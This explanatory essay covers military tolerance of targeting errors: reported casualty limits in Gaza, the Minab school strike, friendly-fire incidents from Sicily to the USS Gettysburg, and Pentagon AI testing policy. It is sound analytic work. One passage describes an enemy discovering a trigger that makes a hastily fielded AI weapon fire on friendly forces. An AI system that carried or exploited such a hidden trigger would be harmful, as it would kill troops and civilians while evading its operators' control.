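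The limit in the later war against Islamic State began much lower. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said in 2021 that the limit was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. He said "we ran zero for the longest time". Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. In Gaza, according to the sources, that number was within the limit for a junior militant. But the American limit rose during the campaign. USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders could by then accept up to 10 expected civilian deaths in some areas.

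In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on homes in Afghanistan to a few narrow conditions because he believed civilian deaths were turning Afghans against his forces. The United States loosened its rules for air strikes there in 2017. Neta Crawford, co-director of the Costs of War project, calculated in 2020 that the number of civilians killed by international air strikes rose by about 330 percent between 2016 and 2019. The number of strikes also rose in those years, so looser rules explain only part of the increase.

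McChrystal's order shows that a force can become less tolerant of civilian deaths during a war. He tightened the rules while his own troops were under attack, and some of them complained that this put them in danger. He had concluded that civilian deaths hurt his side's aims. B. came to a similar view about Gaza afterward, and expected that bereaved families would make it easier for Hamas to recruit in ten years' time.

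### How much other people's lives count

The Israeli army's reported limit on civilian deaths for each junior target rose from zero to 15 or 20 within days. The people at risk remained the same, so their identity can't explain the change by itself. All the sources said that the massacres of 7 October greatly influenced the policy, and two used the word "revenge". The looser rules followed a terrible false negative, as they did after the attack on the Stark.

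Identity may still explain why the limit could rise so far. The officers said that the army did count at least the cost of its bombs. Three of them said that it used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, although an unguided bomb usually destroyed the whole house. B. said that when a looser definition of Hamas brought in police and civil defense workers, it was "a shame to waste bombs" on them. E. said that the army stopped bombing junior men mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah. Some sources also credited American pressure, but none of the sources said that the army stopped because too many civilians had died.

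Experiments can hold the military situation constant and change only who dies. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran and choose between an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 percent preferred it, and support fell only to 48 percent when it would kill two million, 20 times as many. Answering a survey is easier than giving an order, but the result fits the suspicion that people value foreign civilians' lives much less than those of their own soldiers.

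Surveys about autonomous weapons show that the public cares about error rates. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, tested three objections to such weapons on a large sample of Americans: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody is responsible for the outcome, and that a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity. Beliefs about whether the machine erred more than a human-operated weapon significantly affected support. Responsibility had no significant effect, and the evidence for dignity was limited. People who judge this way might accept Lavender's 10 percent error rate if they heard that human analysts did worse.

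Public tolerance for autonomous weapons also depends on whom the weapons protect. In two survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when told that this would protect US troops. They also became more willing to develop the weapons when told that other countries were developing them.

Officers may adopt tools they doubt. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, reported in 2023 that officers could support AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. This attitude differs from automation bias, but it can lead to the same approval. One of Abraham's sources expressed it when he said that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error" and live with it.

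### Precautions in attack

International law treats civilians mistaken for targets separately from bystanders whose harm the attacker knowingly accepts. Article 57 of the main treaty, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is one. For bystanders, the treaty prohibits an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

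Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but both accept the basic duties to take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm. The Pentagon long rejected the presumption of civilian status as a binding rule. In July 2023 it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. This written presumption is the opposite of the one the crew of the Vincennes had to apply when they labeled Flight 655 an "assumed enemy" before shooting it down.

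None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, and a program that errs 10 percent of the time is not unlawful for that reason alone. Lavender's case depends on whether a better check was feasible. Very little checking is feasible when a missile is 90 seconds away, but much more is possible when the target is a man asleep at home and the force has weeks to choose when to strike. An officer who knows that one target in ten is wrong also has a specific reason to check again.

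A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 deaths is also hard to reconcile with the rule on excessive harm, because the military advantage of killing a junior militant varies from one man to the next. The Israeli military appears to agree on the principle, since it insists in its statement that commanders assess every strike separately, but whether they did so is disputed.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian officials have given higher figures. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall was built between the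 two at some point from 2013 to 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that the United States had failed to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. It considered this reckless rather than merely negligent, because US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The findings that Geo News reports do not address AI.

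The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late November. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official told reporters that the delay came from failures that went back years and involved many possible missteps, Egypt Independent reported. In June, President Trump cited an investigation when he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose.

Officials have confirmed that AI played a part in the campaign as a whole. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes, identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had selected the school. No official inquiry has publicly answered their question.

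Unnamed sources have given conflicting accounts of what caused the deadly school strike in Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, summarises press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor explains that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military if they had old information and did not compare old satellite photos with new ones. An outdated database entry could mislead either a person or a program, so the two accounts may describe the same failure.

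US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. If only one target in 200 had been a mistake, there would have been 65 mistakes in the month. The real rate could be higher or lower, and it can't be estimated from the strike on one school. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterward, whether a person or a machine had made the decision. To estimate the rate, investigators would have to examine a random sample of all the strikes, including those nobody has complained about.

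## What militaries change after friendly fire

On the night of 11 July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily shot down 23 Allied transport aircraft and badly damaged 37 more. Two nights later, Allied ships again fired on Allied transports, this time with British paratroopers aboard.

After a fatal friendly fire incident, a military can restrict who may fire, or reroute and mark its aircraft so that gunners don't shoot at them. It can also retrain crews, buy better equipment, punish individuals or rename the event. Restricting fire makes crews less likely to shoot at friendly forces but more likely to let enemies through, while better identification can reduce both errors. Punishing people or renaming the event reduces neither unless it changes how crews behave.

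### Stripes for Normandy

For the Normandy landings of June 1944, Allied planners routed American paratroop aircraft around the invasion fleet, so that they crossed the French coast from the west. The route kept the aircraft out of range of the fleet's guns, which protected them even if a warning to the gunners failed. Off Sicily, gunners had received a warning and fired anyway.

Planners also expected transponder replies from so many aircraft to overwhelm the IFF system, so ground crews painted three white and two black bands around the wings and fuselage of most Allied aircraft other than the heavy bombers. The bands served the same purpose as a valid IFF reply because friendly aircraft were far more likely than enemy aircraft to display them, and unlike transponders, they could not break down. Most units did not receive the order until 3 or 4 June, which gave the Germans little time to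 copy the bands.

It is hard to say how much the stripes helped. Gunners could barely see them at night, when most of the paratroopers flew, so the transport aircraft depended mainly on their route to avoid friendly fire. Allied ships still fired on some striped aircraft by day.

About a month after the landings, commanders had crews remove the stripes from the upper surfaces of aircraft, because they made planes parked in France easy to spot from above. The remaining stripes were gone by the end of 1944. British and French forces painted similar stripes in yellow and black for the Suez operation of 1956.

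### The Gettysburg fires on its own carrier's jets

In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, Iran-backed rebels in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that the Gettysburg used Aegis, as the Vincennes had, and was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernization. A year later the Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation, which Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts.

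The cruiser and the carrier had little practice working together. The Gettysburg had rejoined the strike group three days before the shootdown. In the previous 45 days it had operated with the group for only seven, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A strike group official told investigators that earlier joint training had been a list of tasks to finish, with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

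At around 5 p.m. on 21 December, the Truman's jets left for the group's first strikes on Yemen. The Gettysburg ran the group's air defense, but its crew had not helped plan the mission. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, the cruiser's commander, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

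Several systems that should have identified the jets were failing. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The cruiser's IFF equipment had been unreliable for weeks. It sometimes showed outdated replies, omitted Mode 5 replies or failed to match replies with tracks from other sensors. The sailors on duty were unaware that it was not working. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

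Sailors aboard the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had returned. They labelled two approaching F/A-18 Super Hornets "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles. Early on 22 December, Red Sea time (between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on the 21st), the cruiser fired one missile at each jet. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it struck. The second missile burned out and passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

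At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that the supposed missile now appeared as a friendly track. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight, took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a prompt order might not have saved the second jet, but the delay left the third jet in danger.

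The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed may have done the most harm. Under the firing rule, almost any evidence justifies a shot if no friendly aircraft are in the air. But the carrier's jets were still coming in to land, and at such times a track close to the ship is quite likely to be friendly. An accurate count of the jets still in the air would have corrected the mistake without weakening the ships' defense against the Houthis.

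### The Navy's verdict

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators concluded Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology.

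Hodges's investigators judged him by all the information available to him, and by his ability to understand and reduce the faults in his ship's equipment. This was a stricter standard than the Navy had applied to Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, whom investigators judged by the information he had received. The difference doesn't prove that the Navy had become less tolerant of error in general, because Rogers had killed foreign civilians, while Hodges had fired on the Navy's own pilots.

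Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also blamed himself, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up from the group's faulty equipment and lack of proficiency. The strike group left the IFF faults largely unaddressed, and crews did not properly report them to their superiors. The Navy kept the ships in combat, apparently without anyone having estimated the error rate or decided to accept it.

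The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It omits the IFF and Link 16 faults that the investigators mentioned, so someone who read only the summary would think that the sailors alone had failed.

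It is unclear whether the Navy punished Hodges. The same summary states that the Navy removed the Truman's captain after a collision in February 2025 because it had lost confidence in him. Hodges handed over the Gettysburg on 30 January 2025, after almost two years in command, at what the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presented as an ordinary ceremony. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had disciplined those involved. The measures could include proceedings under military law and requiring sailors to requalify for their posts, but the official saw no obligation to publish the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*.

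Other crews can learn little from a punishment they never hear about. Keeping the discipline secret also risked making the aircrew angrier. Investigators found that accounts of the shootdown had reached social media because the fliers were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable. The admiral who oversaw the investigation advised the Navy to send the report to dozens of units and commands, which would probably help them more than the names of the people disciplined.

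### What the Navy repaired

After the shootdown, engineers found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy put the value of a Super Hornet it lost in May 2025, when an arresting cable failed, at $60 million. The repairs would therefore pay for themselves if they saved one jet, and the same would have been true if the Navy had made them before the Gettysburg fired.

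Years earlier, Pentagon testers had reported false targets and identities that jumped between tracks in the Navy's Mode 5 equipment. The published findings do not show whether any of those faults survived until 2024. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the recent fighting, which officials said had exposed several Aegis software problems. Combat again either revealed problems that testing had missed or gave the Navy a reason to act on ones that testers had already reported.

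The Navy also started 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to build lessons from accidents into future training. It has a mixed record of applying such lessons. In 2017 two destroyers collided with other vessels, and 17 sailors died. Investigators found that the crews were poorly trained, overworked and exhausted, and the Navy promised improvements. Investigators later compared the Truman's 2025 collision directly with those accidents.

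A senior official told Breaking Defense that the Navy had learned from 2017, but could not say "with full confidence" that it had dealt with everything that might go wrong. The official also said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled. A shortage like that can undo good training, because the remaining sailors have less time to practise.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defenses but did not say whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft.

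Reporters soon heard that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Rogoway (2026), the editor of the defense news site TWZ, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on three unnamed sources, that a single F/A-18 shot down all three jets with three missiles. Rogoway could not confirm this, but thought the crews' survival suggested small air-to-air missiles. Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that people familiar with the incident told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* much the same. The two publications may have used some of the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

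Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one hit a base and killed six Americans. A pilot who had just seen the harm an intruder could do had a reason to fire sooner. But an F-15E flies much faster than a typical attack drone, so its speed should have counted strongly against identifying it as one.

The mistake is easier to understand if Iranian jets were also nearby. In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who claimed to have bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two F-5 fighters flying below 50 feet. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that they said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. The men had an obvious interest in taking credit, but CENTCOM's first statement had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft.

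On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that US investigators' leading theory was that a second F-16 had shot it down. Two days later, in its first public explanation, CENTCOM attributed the crash to another American aircraft, based on a preliminary assessment, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). CENTCOM did not identify the type of aircraft, and the full investigation was still under way. Slayton notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16.

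More than 4,000 ships had passed through the strait under American protection. US forces nearby had been escorting merchant ships while defending against Iranian drones and missiles. According to *美 F-16 추락, 아군 오인 사격 가능성 보도 나와* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of American press reports, doing both had made it hard to tell friend from foe.

Crewed aircraft reportedly did the shooting over Kuwait and near the strait, so those losses are more relevant to how much friendly fire armed forces tolerate than to automation. The Gettysburg is better evidence about automation because its crew trusted a picture of the sky that computers had assembled from faulty data.

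### "Incorrect targeting"

On the day CENTCOM published its assessment of the F-16, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). Parnell said there was nothing friendly about it and that troops deserved "the most accurate terminology" (Cunningham, 2026). Amy McGrath, a retired fighter pilot and former Senate candidate, accused the Pentagon of "trying to whitewash what happened" (Raw Story, 2026).

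Parnell was right that the old term sounds milder than the event, and the new one makes clear that somebody made an error. But it leaves out who was hit. "Incorrect targeting" also covers an attack on a school that planners mistook for a barracks, or a missile fired at an empty building. If officials file all of these under one heading, analysts will find it harder to count fratricide or compare this war with earlier ones.

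In March, after Kuwaitis shot down American jets, CENTCOM put "Friendly Fire Incident" in the headline of its statement. It dropped the phrase in December, when the shooter was American. The timing gives reason for suspicion, but one change of wording does not establish a motive. The new term will do little harm if the Pentagon keeps recording whose forces fired and whom they hit.

### Which changes last

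A correction is more likely to last if it is easy to maintain and does not depend on anyone's memory. Repaired software stays on a ship after the crew who needed it have left, though equipment can still break and new software can bring new faults. The Gettysburg had a bad IFF display despite its recent modernization. Training fades faster because people move on. Hodges spent less than two years in command, so a lesson that only captains know has to be taught to each new one.

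Restrictions on firing are probably least durable when the enemy is active, because they let some attackers through every day. The Air Force could bar Patriot crews from firing on their own authority in 2003 because no Iraqi aircraft were challenging the coalition and few missiles were left. After the Vincennes shootdown, when US ships were still at risk of attack, the Navy kept its firing rules and turned to displays and training. After the Gettysburg shootdown, when the Houthis were still attacking, it again announced repairs and training. The Navy withheld much of the investigation, so it may also have tightened its firing rules without announcing it.

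Those cases suggest that forces restrict fire when the threat is low and try to improve identification when it is high. The threshold formula leads to much the same policy, so varying standards with the threat is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But the pattern rests on three cases, which differed in more than the threat. The Air Force had its own pilots to protect, while the Vincennes killed civilians from an enemy country.

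Repeated friendly-fire accidents do not prove that a military tolerates them. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four American fighters lost to friendly fire in just over nine months of war, but in only two incidents, because one Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three. If such incidents occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average number in a period of that length runs from 0.24 to 7.2. That range is too wide to show whether American and allied forces have become more or less careful. Researchers would also need to know the number of friendly flights to distinguish greater tolerance of accidents from more encounters between friendly forces.

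Friendly fire also happens outside major battles. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down over northern Iraq. The helicopters were supporting a peacekeeping mission. An IFF failure contributed, according to NDU Press (2023), and neither the pilots nor the crew of a radar plane monitoring the area identified the helicopters correctly. In May 2020, an Iranian warship hit one of Iran's own support vessels during an exercise, killing 19 sailors.

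Tolerance of error is easier to demonstrate when people knew of a fault and left it alone. The Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly before the shootdown, and sailors had noticed, but the strike group had done little about it. Heavier traffic in the Red Sea cannot explain that neglect, although the pace of operations may have made repairs harder. No comparable evidence is public for the shootdowns in Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz. Investigators would need to check whether crews had reported identification problems beforehand and what their commanders did about them.

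## The Pentagon's wartime approach to AI testing

The Gettysburg's strike group kept fighting with faulty identification equipment, apparently without anyone deciding to accept the risk. The Pentagon decided in advance, and in writing, to accept risks from AI. On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the United States went to war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, he told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war".

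### The January memorandum

Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. If he meant this, he ranked speed above making sure that a system behaves as intended. But he did not define the word, and in a memorandum about bureaucracy it might also mean agreement among offices.

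On either reading, Hegseth weighed the harm of fielding a system too late against the harm of fielding it too early, and gave the same answer for every AI system the Pentagon uses. The strategy covers both chatbots for three million civilian and military staff and Agent Network, a project to build AI agents that help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A balance that suits chatbots, whose mistakes may waste an hour, could be badly wrong for targeting, where a mistake can kill a family.

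He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to get the newest commercial models to troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The office must also report monthly on how fast its leading projects deploy. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets every month, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

Hegseth's sentence on testing is ambiguous. He wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. Taken literally, this could mean removing whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing itself among the obstacles.

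Thirty days is enough for some tests. A computer can run a new model through 30,000 recorded radar tracks in hours, which by the rule of three is enough to check a limit of one error in 10,000. Tests with real crews take much longer. A crew that works through 100 friendly tracks a day would see 3,000 in 30 days, and even with no errors, that would show only that the rate is below one in 1,000. Reaching 30,000 tracks would take 300 days, and by then the manufacturer would probably have replaced the model. Tests on recorded data don't measure automation bias, which arises only when people use the system.

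### What the board cannot waive

The board has no power over acts of Congress, one of which bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing. This law protects against another Mark 14, but it probably does little about a commercial language model that the Pentagon rents and updates every few weeks, because such a model is not normally a major weapon program.

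Another act concerns Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or a successor. The section does not prohibit waivers, but the notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last.

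The board cannot set aside the law of war either, so attackers must still take feasible precautions to verify their targets, regardless of the Pentagon's rules for buying software. But a commander who has never seen a program's error rate will struggle to judge whether a target needs another check.

### Fewer testers and earlier purchases

Hegseth had already reduced the Pentagon's capacity to find errors. In May 2025 he ordered DOT&E, the operational testing office, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that much of its work duplicated testing done elsewhere in the department. The armed services run most of their own trials, but they also sponsor the equipment they test, and DOT&E exists partly to check their conclusions.

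According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's budget by two-thirds if Congress approves it.

A smaller DOT&E is less likely to find a weapon's faults before combat, although the cuts don't make the weapon itself less accurate. The office reported false targets and identities jumping between tracks in the Navy's Mode 5 equipment, and it warned about approving production based on an inadequate assessment. With fewer people to write such reports, the Pentagon and Congress will more often have to accept an error rate that nobody has measured.

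In November 2025 Hegseth also announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. He told manufacturers that the Pentagon would buy an "85 percent solution" and improve it over time, accepting more risk in procurement to reduce the risk to troops in battle. That can be sound under the condition for early use, as it was when the Navy rightly accepted a fuze that failed half the time.

But officials cannot tell from the 85 percent figure what the missing 15 percent is. A drone that flies 85 percent of the desired distance is still useful, and its crew knows its limits. An interceptor that meets every requirement except reliable identification of friendly aircraft might also count as an 85 percent solution. The fuze's developers distinguished between these kinds of failure by setting a much stricter limit for muzzle bursts than for duds. Officials who generally prefer incomplete systems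 do not make that distinction unless they add a separate limit for dangerous failures.

### Rewriting the directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. One stated purpose of the 2023 version is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

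Weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if a person supervises and can stop them. The exemption probably covers Aegis and the Patriot in automatic mode. It makes sense when missiles arrive within minutes, but it also exempts the kind of system behind much of the known fratricide by automated air defenses.

The directive's rules are for weapons, so they may not cover programs that only recommend targets, as Lavender reportedly did. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Outsiders also know little about how well the current reviews work. The Pentagon has disclosed very little about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s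 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

On 5 June 2026, more than three months into the Iran war, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review it every year after that. The deadline, set in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December.

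Trump's order calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable, tested and validated. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the order as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. That fits the order's overall direction, but the order gives testers more support than Hegseth's memorandum did.

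Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected to the deadline. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that an ally would expel US forces from its bases.

This last risk affects how officials should interpret test results. Ordinary trials measure how often a system errs by accident, but an enemy can search for a signal or pattern that makes the system fire on friendly forces, and then use it repeatedly. A system with an accidental error rate of one in 10,000 could fail every time the enemy used that trick. Testers can find such weaknesses only if someone plays the enemy and has time to look for them.

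In its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but it also wanted to put the directive's review process into law. DOT&E would have to ensure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If Congress enacts the text, the office will have more work to do, possibly with a third of the money.

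The committee also proposed a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could help more than another review, because near misses are much more common than shootdowns. With such a record, other units might have learned of the Patriot's false missile tracks in 2003.

### Recording the risk of inaction

Hegseth has since applied the January approach to defenses against drones. In a memorandum dated 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that legal reviews remain in place but mentions no matching record of the risks of acting, such as jamming or shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft.

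A label on a form can change the threshold an official applies. Refusing a request puts a possible false negative on record under his name, while a possible false positive from approving it goes unrecorded until something crashes. Navy captains faced a similar imbalance after the attack on the USS Stark, when holding fire had ended one officer's career. The imbalance matters most over bases in the United States, where recent drone incursions partly prompted the order. Nearly everything in the sky there is harmless, so under the threshold formula, firing requires strong evidence.

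Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Its planners aim for a first working version by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect the defense secretary to delegate his existing powers.

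### The case for speed

Delay also kills people, as it did at Dhahran while the corrected Patriot software was on its way. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

People outside the Pentagon agree that it has been slow. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the military for the "lagging pace" at which it buys new technology and for being slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article on legal reviews of weapons, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do.

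Keeping an old model can also be risky. If the new one makes fewer mistakes, every week of extra testing exposes people to errors that engineers have already fixed. In his memorandum, Hegseth also promises to collect user feedback "within days not years", so that the Pentagon could find faults while a model is in use and correct them quickly.

Whether early use then reduces errors depends on how soon people notice a bad model. Suppose that analysts receive 10,000 recommendations a month from a program that gets 1,000 of them wrong. A new version would probably get only 800 wrong, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden fault and would get 2,000 wrong. One month of testing would reveal the fault. If the Pentagon skips the test and users need m months to notice the fault, the expected number of errors it avoids is:

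0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 × m = 180 − 100m

If users notice the problem within a week, skipping the test avoids about 155 errors. If they take 1.8 months, both choices lead to the same number of errors. If they take 21 months, the time the Navy took to correct the Mark 14 torpedo, skipping the test causes about 1,900 additional errors. This example uses hypothetical numbers and treats all errors as equally harmful, but it shows why one policy does not suit every use of AI.

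Quick feedback justifies fielding AI systems early, but it is hardest to get in targeting, where errors do the most harm. The case for speed is strong for coding assistants because a programmer notices within minutes when the code doesn't run. An analyst who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out, particularly if nobody examines the strike afterward.

### Oversight as an exception

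The strongest criticism of the January memorandum comes from *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law article on government contracting, which argues that Hegseth turned oversight from a baseline requirement into an exception that officials negotiate. Program managers used to need permission to skip a test, but now the people who require the test may have to defend it before a board whose stated purpose is to remove barriers.

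Hegseth requires anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data to justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. He set no comparable deadline for justifying a waiver. He also did not require the board to estimate how many errors a waiver might cause or to publish its decisions, though it could do both voluntarily.

The article also warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs have thinned the Pentagon's contracting staff, leaving fewer experts to help officials use their new discretion to waive rules well. The memorandum adds to the staff's work by making "model objectivity" a main buying criterion without explaining how to measure it.

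Some of the old requirements may deserve to be dropped. Repeating a security approval that another office has already granted causes delay without finding new faults, and Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's approvals. The criticism of dropping requirements applies more strongly to tests that measure something nobody else has measured. The memorandum gives the board no instructions for distinguishing these tests from repeated approvals.

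### Anthropic and the question of reliability

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, disagreed about whether current models were ready to run weapons. Hegseth's memorandum called for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a supplier's models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

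Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February statement that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would endanger American troops and civilians. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

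Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use AI in weapons without human involvement. They argued that law and existing policy already governed such weapons, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The argument about authority is reasonable, because a commander cannot depend on a tool whose maker may withdraw it during a battle. But it is not a reply to Amodei's claim that the models make too many mistakes.

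Neither side published an error rate for a model controlling a weapon. "Not reliable enough" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the task, the harm from each error, and what a human crew would do instead. The maker of a model knows its weaknesses better than most customers do, which gives Amodei's warning some weight. He also had a commercial interest in his company's reputation for safety, although the company lost a major customer in the Pentagon.

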